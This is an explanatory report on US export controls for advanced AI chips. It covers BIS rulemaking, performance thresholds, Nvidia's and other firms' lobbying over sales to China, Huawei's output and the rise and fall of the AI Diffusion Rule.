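# Industry Lobbying and Allied Coordination in US AI Chip Export Controls

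## How US chip export rules are made and who can change them

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. Under these export controls, a firm must get a government licence before it ships a controlled product to certain countries or buyers, and the government may refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules, justifies them on military grounds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set most of the chip limits in use today, argues that advanced AI models can improve the design of weapons and the speed and accuracy of military decisions. Early measures in 2019 and 2020 targeted individual Chinese companies, but since October 2022 the rules have covered China as a whole. Because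 a lot of money depends on the wording of the rules, chip designers, cloud providers, toolmakers and allied governments all try to influence it, though they want different things.

### Who makes the chips and the machines

Nvidia and AMD, the best-known American designers of AI chips, own no chip factories. They send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies. Their main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China's leading foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Foundries buy their equipment from toolmakers. The US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that five toolmakers hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one is Dutch (ASML) and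 one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron).

The five toolmakers' businesses overlap only in part. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete in machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material, while KLA specialises in inspection. ASML makes lithography machines, which print the circuits, and holds about 83 per cent of that segment. It is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*), which are needed to make the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government has kept EUV out of China, so the best lithography machines that Chinese factories have been able to buy are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology. Factories also rely on the toolmakers for maintenance, spare parts and upgrades after a sale.

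The US can restrict China's access to chips on its own more effectively than it can restrict access to chipmaking tools. American firms lead in chip design, so a rule that binds only them takes the best products off the Chinese market. If a rule on tools bound only American firms, a Chinese factory could still order a comparable etching machine from Tokyo Electron, and the rule would not affect ASML's machines, which have no American competitor.

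### What the law permits

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president the power to control these exports. Congress passed it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill, to which members often attach other measures because it nearly always passes. The Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, supports arguments both for and against controls. The government may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and must keep checking whether they harm American technological leadership, which the text ties to the ability of American firms to compete abroad. It must also seek the cooperation of other governments. According to the Act, unilateral controls generally work less well on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. But the statement also calls for restricting goods that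 would add significantly to a rival's military potential, and for preserving American military superiority.

Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule, take comments on it and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. The Act exempts export controls from these requirements, including the ordinary route to judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The president need only notify one committee in each chamber of Congress in advance and explain the change. A company that objects to a chip rule therefore has much more to gain from access to the officials who draft it than from a lawsuit over procedure.

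The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually issues chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before it has considered any comments. It received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them a year later. Companies complained that the rule had given them no time to prepare, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on machines and parts. The November 2026 rule on remote access, meaning the use of controlled chips over the internet, took effect on publication, while comments stay open until January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also skip the interim stage, as it did with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026 as a final rule with no prior comment period.

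### Performance thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The starting point for most controls is the Commerce Control List, which describes products by their technical traits. The entry for AI chips, number 3A090, depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, exactly the main threshold. A chip that performs 300 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992. Its successors, the H100 and H200, score about 16,000 each, which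 matches the estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that 750 of them add up to 12 million.

Chip designers can use published limits to work out what they may still sell. In October 2022 BIS restricted only chips that had both a score of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link of 400 gigabytes a second, and later sold a similarly modified H100 as the H800. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a licence. Allen and Goldston report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, and BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

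BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped link speed, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The aim was to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Three chips of 1,600 TPP add up to 4,800. If each measures 270 square millimetres, its density is 5.9 and it falls into the most restricted class. Spread the same 1,600 over 600 square millimetres and the density is 2.7, low enough to escape, but the buyer now pays for more than twice the silicon. Under this test a data-centre chip is subject to control

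- at 4,800 TPP, whatever its density;
- at 2,400 TPP, if its density is 1.6 or more;
- at 1,600 TPP, if its density is 3.2 or more.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It falls 32 points below the second line and stays below the density in the third. Nvidia kept its memory fast, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, because memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model and the limits did not cover it. BIS has since begun to count it. The January 2026 rule sets a ceiling of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth for chips that may get easier treatment. This time BIS fitted the limits to two chips already on sale, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

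### Buyers, countries, licences and foreign-made goods

A threshold determines which products the rules cover, but BIS must also decide whose purchases need a licence. The Entity List names particular foreign organisations, while a country-wide control applies to every buyer in a country. The House Select Committee on the CCP considers the Entity List inadequate for toolmaking equipment. BIS added SMIC to the list in 2020 but adopted a permissive licence policy and kept approving sales to it. The committee also reports that Chinese companies can move their purchases to new firms not yet listed. A country-wide control prevents this inside China, but it also stops sales to buyers who raise no concerns. BIS can also restrict particular uses, such as the production of advanced chips, and the work of American citizens and companies. Since October 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence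 to support advanced chip production in China, even when no American product is involved.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of approval, the requirement delays a sale and leaves a record of it. A presumption of denial makes the requirement close to a ban, and under a policy of denial, officials must refuse applications as a rule. Case-by-case review falls between approval and denial and gives officials the most discretion.

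The rules also cover some goods that never enter the United States. They apply to goods made in or shipped from the country and to foreign goods with more than a minimal share of American content, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) adds foreign goods made with American technology or software, or in a plant whose equipment derives from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and in 2022 used the same method against other Chinese organisations, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. Those organisations are marked "footnote 4" on the Entity List. Under the rule set out in BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*, a foreign product made with certain American technology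 needs a licence if the seller knows that a marked organisation is party to the deal, or that the product will go into something such an organisation makes, buys or orders.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) greatly expanded the authority the US claims over foreign-made goods. It covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. Allen and Goldston observe that a chip counts as American if its maker used American machines, and nearly every chip is made that way. In principle, Washington can therefore claim authority over machines from ASML or Tokyo Electron without their governments' consent, though the consequences of doing so are harder to determine.

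### Where outsiders can influence a rule

Industry can influence a rule before it is drafted. Industry experts sit on BIS's technical advisory committees, which BIS consulted before the October 2022 rule. BIS says it later worked with them "extensively" to revise the limits for AI chips. Other departments also shape the rules, and sometimes lead. BIS announced the November 2026 rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it at all. A company with good contacts only at Commerce would not have reached the officials behind that rule.

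Public comments come next, and some lead to changes. The 2022 rule had covered any product elsewhere on the control list that met the limits for AI chips. Exporters called this unworkable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced it with specific entries in nine product categories. One member of Congress submitted a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and would send business to foreign suppliers, and BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. BIS also described its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which deals with the checks that foundries make on their customers, as a response to public requests. These are mostly changes to how a rule works, and the October 2023 rule, in which BIS responded to the complaints, covered more chips and more countries than the 2022 rule.

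Companies and officials can bargain over licence conditions without changing the technical limits. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The exporter must certify that American orders will not be delayed, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are shipped. President Trump had announced the policy in December 2025, together with a 25 per cent fee for the US government (JD Supra, 2026).

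Allied governments make their case through diplomacy. The older forum for this, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires unanimous agreement among its members, who include Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* explains that some policymakers came to favour smaller groups of like-minded states because consensus is hard to reach in such bodies. The 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan is the main example for chips.

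Congress can also write a control itself. In April 2024 it passed a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for Iran into law, which the Commerce Secretary can waive and which expires after seven years. Several 2026 bills would do something similar for chips or chipmaking tools, and the obvious way to pass them is to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

### Five ways to be strict

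Rules can be stricter or more permissive on at least five counts, and it helps to keep them apart.

| | Stricter | More permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Items | October 2023: BIS adds the density test | October 2023: BIS leaves out chips below 4,800 TPP that are not meant for data centres |
| Buyers | December 2024: BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List | November 2026: most buyers with US headquarters escape a new licence requirement in five countries |
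| Countries | October 2023: the chip controls reach beyond China and Macau | May 2025: BIS stops enforcing a worldwide licence requirement |
| Licence policy | October 2023: BIS presumes denial for data-centre chips in the top class bound for China | January 2026: BIS reviews H200-class chips for China case by case |
| Ease of reversal | April 2024: Congress writes the Iran FDPR into law | May 2025: an instruction to enforcement staff suspends a rule |

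Repealing a statute takes another act of Congress, but BIS can drop its own rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, among the most ambitious controls BIS has issued, set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. Four months later, the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

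A single measure often tightens some controls and loosens others, so anyone who says that lobbying "weakened" a rule needs to specify which part. In October 2023 BIS covered more chips and more countries, but also let exporters ship some less powerful chips after giving notice and presumed approval for many destinations outside the arms-embargoed group that includes China. In January 2026 it relaxed licence policy for exports to China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere.

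### Main measures, 2019 to December 2026

- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- May 2020: BIS writes an FDPR aimed at Huawei, and widens it in August.
- December 2020: BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List.
- October 2022: BIS imposes country-wide controls on advanced AI chips and toolmaking equipment for China.
- January 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security extends the controls to Macau, and the United States reaches its understanding with the Netherlands and Japan.
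- October 2023: BIS adds performance density and widens the list of countries.
- April 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security revises and clarifies the October 2023 rules.
- December 2024: BIS expands the FDPR, restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more companies.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and the due-diligence rule for foundries.
- April 2025: The government requires a licence for H20 sales to China, and in July agrees to grant such licences.
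- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates, then suspends the change for a year in November.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that H200 sales to China may go ahead for a 25 per cent fee.
- January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

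## The chip designers' case for selling to China

Nvidia has made the fullest public case for selling American AI chips to China, usually through its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In December 2026 Huang made the case to House members in a closed interview and then to the Senate Banking Committee, which also asked about chip smuggling and Huang's relationship with a former executive of an Nvidia customer. Huang's central claim is that sales serve the national interest because the United States will have more influence if other countries, including China, build their AI on American chips. Nvidia also has a financial interest in these sales. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to the company that year if it could offer competitive products there, Fortune (2025) reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk,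 according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Sales that benefit Nvidia may not benefit the country, so each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips. They program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's platform, and have to rewrite and retune code to move a large model to another maker's chips. If Chinese developers stay on CUDA, their work adds to the American standard, and Washington keeps a technology it could later withhold. Huang argued in October 2025 that the US can win in AI if the world, including China's huge developer base, runs on Nvidia systems, according to The Japan Times' *Nvidia will build AI supercomputers for U.S. Energy Department* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made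 a similar argument when he defended sales of Nvidia's H200 as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the premise. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites his view that sales would boost China's chip industry. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) quotes him more fully, arguing that China will build that industry "one way or another" but needs many years to do it, so American chips only help China in the meantime. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers. The disagreement depends on whether American policy affects China's effort to replace American chips. If it does not, sales give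 China more computing power without delaying that effort.

Developers' behaviour partly supports both sides. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips and their software. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4, but not Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, as The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) notes, and V4 was a large step towards that. This is the shift Huang warned of. But V4 also comes in formats that work with CUDA, and many Chinese companies still want American hardware. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China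 as pressure mounts*, which quotes Lau, also describes a study that found numerical traces in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

A good deal of Chinese reliance on Nvidia has survived four years of controls through smuggled and rented chips. That makes it harder to argue that licensed sales are necessary to preserve it, though Huang could fairly reply that neither smuggling nor renting is a stable base for a standard. A further weakness of the leverage argument is that dependence gives Washington power only if it is willing to cut off supply, and buyers who expect a cutoff have a reason to develop an alternative. The US has changed what Nvidia may sell to China several times since 2022, so Chinese buyers have had plenty of warning.

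### Huawei's protected home market

In his statement to the House, Huang argues that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to build scale and develop competing standards. Huawei could then expand abroad, as it did with 5G telecoms equipment. CBS News published the full text in *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. The argument is plausible because secure orders bring in cash and production experience, and thousands of users find faults in the software.

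Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, Tom's Hardware reports. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei has also brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

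Huawei's chip output is less certain. The US government estimated in 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg's sources gave higher numbers. They said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, twice the 2025 volume, according to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*. Tom's Hardware reports a newer target for the 910C's successor, the 950PR.

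| Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at most 200,000 | AI chips, US government estimate |
| 2025 | about 300,000 | Ascend 910C, implied by Bloomberg's sources |
| 2026 | about 600,000 | Ascend 910C, planned in 2025 |
| 2026 | up to 1.6 million | dies (pieces of chip silicon) for all Ascend models, including stock |
| 2026 | about 750,000 | Ascend 950PR, newer target |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of these chips, and the 950PR may have replaced part of the earlier plan.

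Nvidia reports revenue, not the number of chips it makes, so the comparison with American output is rough. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that its data-centre business took in $89.0 billion in the three months to July 2026. At that rate, it earns Huawei's expected revenue for the whole year in about 12 days. The gap in computing power is probably smaller, because Nvidia charges high prices and its total includes networking equipment. MEXC News puts Nvidia's 2024 sales of the H20, its weaker chip for China, at about a million units, more than three times the higher estimate of Huawei's output a year later.

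Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). SMIC, which makes Huawei's 950PR chip, works without EUV machines and gets far fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does, according to Tom's Hardware. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an extra Nvidia chip in China adds to the country's computing power and takes few or no sales from Huawei.

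This is a serious problem for the protected-market argument today, but less so in the longer term. The shortage has raised the price of the 950PR by about 20 per cent, and high prices and full order books help pay for new factories. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold over two years, though that depends partly on which machines China can buy or build. If SMIC succeeds, American chips would start to take sales from Huawei, and Huang's argument would be much stronger.

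### Beijing's limits on the H200

Both American controls and China's own policies protect Huawei. In autumn 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had not applied for licences because the Chinese had "made it very clear" that they did not want Nvidia in China, TechInformed reported. After President Trump approved H200 sales that December, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed, and considered allowing imports only if buyers also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

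In late February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports. In May Nvidia again reported no H200 revenue from China, which The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia's Blockbuster Sales Growth* attributed to Beijing's refusal to approve sales. The first shipments made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

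Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. That figure, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November without giving a reason. By then about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to Reuters figures in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The number of chips held in Hong Kong equals Huawei's planned output of the 910C for 2026.

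Beijing seems to believe the dependence argument, since it treats reliance on American chips as a danger and will give up a great deal of computing power to avoid it. But a government that thinks this way will not let the dependence grow, whatever Washington permits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had pointed out in February that Beijing could approve imports selectively to limit the spread of American chips and support its own. The deliveries fit that description, with some H200s going to the leading developers and most of the remaining demand kept for Huawei. China therefore gets the benefit that Amodei worries about without giving the US much of the influence that Huang promises.

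Huang's partial answer, given to reporters in December 2025, was that China would not accept degraded chips and that the US should offer "the most competitive chips we can", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, and Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. Beijing might have welcomed a newer chip, but Washington never licensed one, so nobody can check. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests, though, that Chinese companies wanted even the older chip and that their government was the obstacle.

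It is also possible that the controls of 2022 and 2023 hardened Beijing's attitude, and that China would have stayed open to Nvidia without them. If so, Huang was right about the original decision. But relaxing the rules now still might not win the market back, and the first attempt largely failed.

### What Chinese revenue pays for

Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many the company sells, so a larger market supports more research. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Export Control*, a 2022 policy page from the trade body for American chip companies, notes that the industry invests about a fifth of its revenue in research and development. By this reasoning, losing sales in China would reduce research in America.

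The loss of Chinese sales costs Nvidia's shareholders money, but it isn't holding back the company's research. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development, 62 per cent more than a year earlier, with almost no licensed sales of AI chips to China. That was about 7.5 per cent of revenue. It spent $39.0 billion over the same period buying back its own shares (Nvidia, 2026). If Nvidia captured the full $50 billion that Huang sees in China and spent the same share of it on research, its research budget would grow by about $3.8 billion a year. It could fund that increase today by cutting its buybacks by a twentieth. Lost sales may do more to limit research at a company with less cash, or at Nvidia itself if demand elsewhere fell.

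How much Nvidia still earns from China is disputed. The Daily Upside reports that China once supplied up to 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Huang has said that the company's market share there has dropped to zero. Warren challenged this in a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, citing an allegation by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Culper is a short seller and profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its estimate needs care. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had complied with the law but acknowledged that people had smuggled computers with its chips into China, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). The reported $2.4 billion covers only licensed sales.

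### Whether American buyers lost chips

Huang accepts that American customers should come first. In November 2025, weeks before Trump approved H200 sales to China, Nvidia said that cloud providers had sold out of its chips. The volume cap and supply conditions in the January 2026 rule are meant to keep those sales from worsening the shortage.

Those conditions are hard to verify from outside. Selling an H200 to Alibaba deprives an American buyer of a Rubin chip only if the two products compete for the same factory time, memory or packaging, and Nvidia does not publish how it divides these. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do compete. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, replied that the backlog of orders was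 so large that the rule would not affect total revenue, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports.

If Kress is right, other customers would buy any chips Nvidia doesn't sell to China, at least the newest ones. Selling to China would then probably leave fewer chips for other buyers while supply is short, and Nvidia would lose little money by staying out of the Chinese market. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were the worst outcome on any view, because they served neither American nor Chinese users.

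### Buyers in other countries

Nvidia objects even more strongly to rules that cover friendly countries. In a blog post, it attacked the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which introduced worldwide licensing. Fortune (2025) described the post as a break with the company's long reluctance to take sides in Washington. Nvidia worries that a buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia who has to wait for an American licence will choose another supplier. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that delays of even a few days can drive buyers to other suppliers.

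Huang adds a security argument, and it is one of the better ones. According to the House statement, Washington can do more to shape who gets access to the most advanced systems when other countries build on American technology. With the November 2026 rule, for example, BIS could restrict what data centres abroad offer to Chinese customers because those data centres run on American chips. It would have no comparable power over data centres that run on Huawei's.

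A buyer can switch only if a rival has chips to sell. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, and few other companies could fill a large order. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months, too soon to learn much about how buyers would have reacted. The risk of losing customers in third countries, like the risk from Huawei's home market, depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

### What the companies concede, and where they differ

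Nvidia accepts some limits on chip sales. Huang told the House that not every sale should be permitted, that national security must set the boundaries, and that America should have the best chips first and in the greatest numbers. The day before, on 30 November, the company accepted "appropriate limits" on which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. It will also require some foreign cloud providers to use software that verifies where their chips are, and it supports writing the remote-access rules into law, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies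 to Senate committee* (2026).

Huang had told reporters a year earlier that Nvidia supported export controls. Nvidia's support for tracking and a remote-access law is more specific, and the company gave it under heavy political pressure. Most of the argument is about where the limits should fall, and Nvidia has left that decision to Congress and the administration.

AMD has a similar commercial stake. It was part of the August 2025 deal that gave the US government 15 per cent of certain chip sales to China, and its MI325X gets the same case-by-case review as the H200. But the dependence argument applies less well to AMD, because most of the lock-in comes from Nvidia's CUDA. A Chinese developer who rewrites software to stop relying on CUDA may switch to either AMD or Huawei.

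In principles that predate the controls of October 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association calls for precise lists, quick licensing and controls that many countries apply together. With few exceptions, it opposes controls on goods that foreign suppliers can also provide. It is unclear whether AI chips count as such goods, because China can buy Huawei's Ascend chips but not enough of them. The preference for joint controls is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's case. If every allied government barred its companies from selling AI chips to China, the association's complaint about unfair foreign competition would mostly disappear, but Huawei's home market would be better protected than ever.

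## What cloud providers and AI developers want from the rules

Nvidia's biggest American customers share only some of its aims. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle buy AI chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. They have two reasons to favour limits on chip sales to China. While chips are scarce, a shipment to Alibaba can lengthen Microsoft's wait, and Alibaba competes with Microsoft for cloud customers across Asia. But the American companies also build data centres in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf, where limits on chips hold back their business. In 2025 Microsoft publicly and Amazon privately backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Mint's *Amazon and Microsoft back effort that would restrict Nvidia's exports to China* reports that they were persuaded by a clause exempting their foreign sites from licensing.

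AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need huge amounts of computing power to train their models, and they compete directly with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls than most chip designers or cloud providers want. The AI Diffusion Rule exposed these differences because it limited chip exports to most of the world, not only to China.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

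The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could use an exception to buy without one (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Officials would presume denial for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. For all other countries, they would presume approval until the country reached its cap.

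The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A buyer in the middle group could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War and warns that it would set off a race for quota among importers in each country.

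Companies could avoid the caps by becoming approved operators, or "validated end users". BIS offered two kinds of approval:

- Universal approval, for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, let an operator build data centres almost anywhere with a single authorisation. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them.
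- National approval, for companies from any country not under an arms embargo, covered particular sites up to a set size. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, it could give one company more than six times the allowance of its whole country.

The percentages favoured very large operators. An American cloud provider with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in India, more than all of India's unapproved operators could together import under the cap. The same provider could not have moved most of its new capacity to the Gulf, however cheap the power there. The rule therefore restricted the big cloud companies but also gave them some protection against local rivals.

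The rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A company needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which affected OpenAI and Anthropic more than developers who publish their weights.

### What the companies asked for

In a blog post in early January 2025, before the rule was published, Oracle executive vice-president Ken Glueck argued that it would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 per cent and give that market to China. The figure is hard to accept, since the rule set no caps for the United States and 18 allies, home to most of the largest buyers. But Oracle had a particular reason to worry, because three months earlier it had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, which was in the middle group.

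Nvidia wanted the rule withdrawn. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, also urged the Commerce Department not to issue it.

Microsoft took a more selective position. When the rule came out, its president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could meet the security standards. In February 2025 Smith asked the Trump administration to keep those standards but remove the caps on the middle group, arguing that friendly countries would otherwise turn to China for AI infrastructure. This would have suited Microsoft, because strict security requirements are easier for a company of its size to meet than for a small competitor, and the caps limited how much its customers abroad could grow.

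In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers of countries but opening the top one to those that committed to democratic principles for AI. It wanted those countries to restrict Chinese equipment and models. Two months later, OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates with Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. The UAE had been in the middle tier, so a broader top tier, or no tiers at all, would help the project.

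Anthropic was the exception, supporting the Diffusion Rule in comments published in April 2025 and asking for parts of it to be stricter. It wanted to lower the amount that buyers in the middle group could import without a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into several small ones. It also asked for more money for enforcement, but proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

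### The countries in the middle

The list of favoured allies included ten members of the European Union and left out the other 17. On the day the rule appeared, two members of the European Commission objected that it treated EU countries differently. They described European purchases as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split created a practical difficulty because the EU is a single market. A cloud company in Germany could buy servers freely but might need an American licence to move them to its own site in Poland.

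The Gulf states could offer Washington concessions as well as complain. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025, while President Trump was touring the Gulf, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the country's unapproved buyers to a total of about 50,000 over three years.

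During the same trip, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters were due to start complying with most of it two days later, on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry, partners and allies were all protesting at the time. Because they were all pushing in the same direction, and Trump already preferred to bargain with countries one by one, it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed to the decision. Oracle and Nvidia got the result they wanted. The decision removed the caps Microsoft opposed, but also the security standards it supported, and Anthropic lost a rule it had supported.

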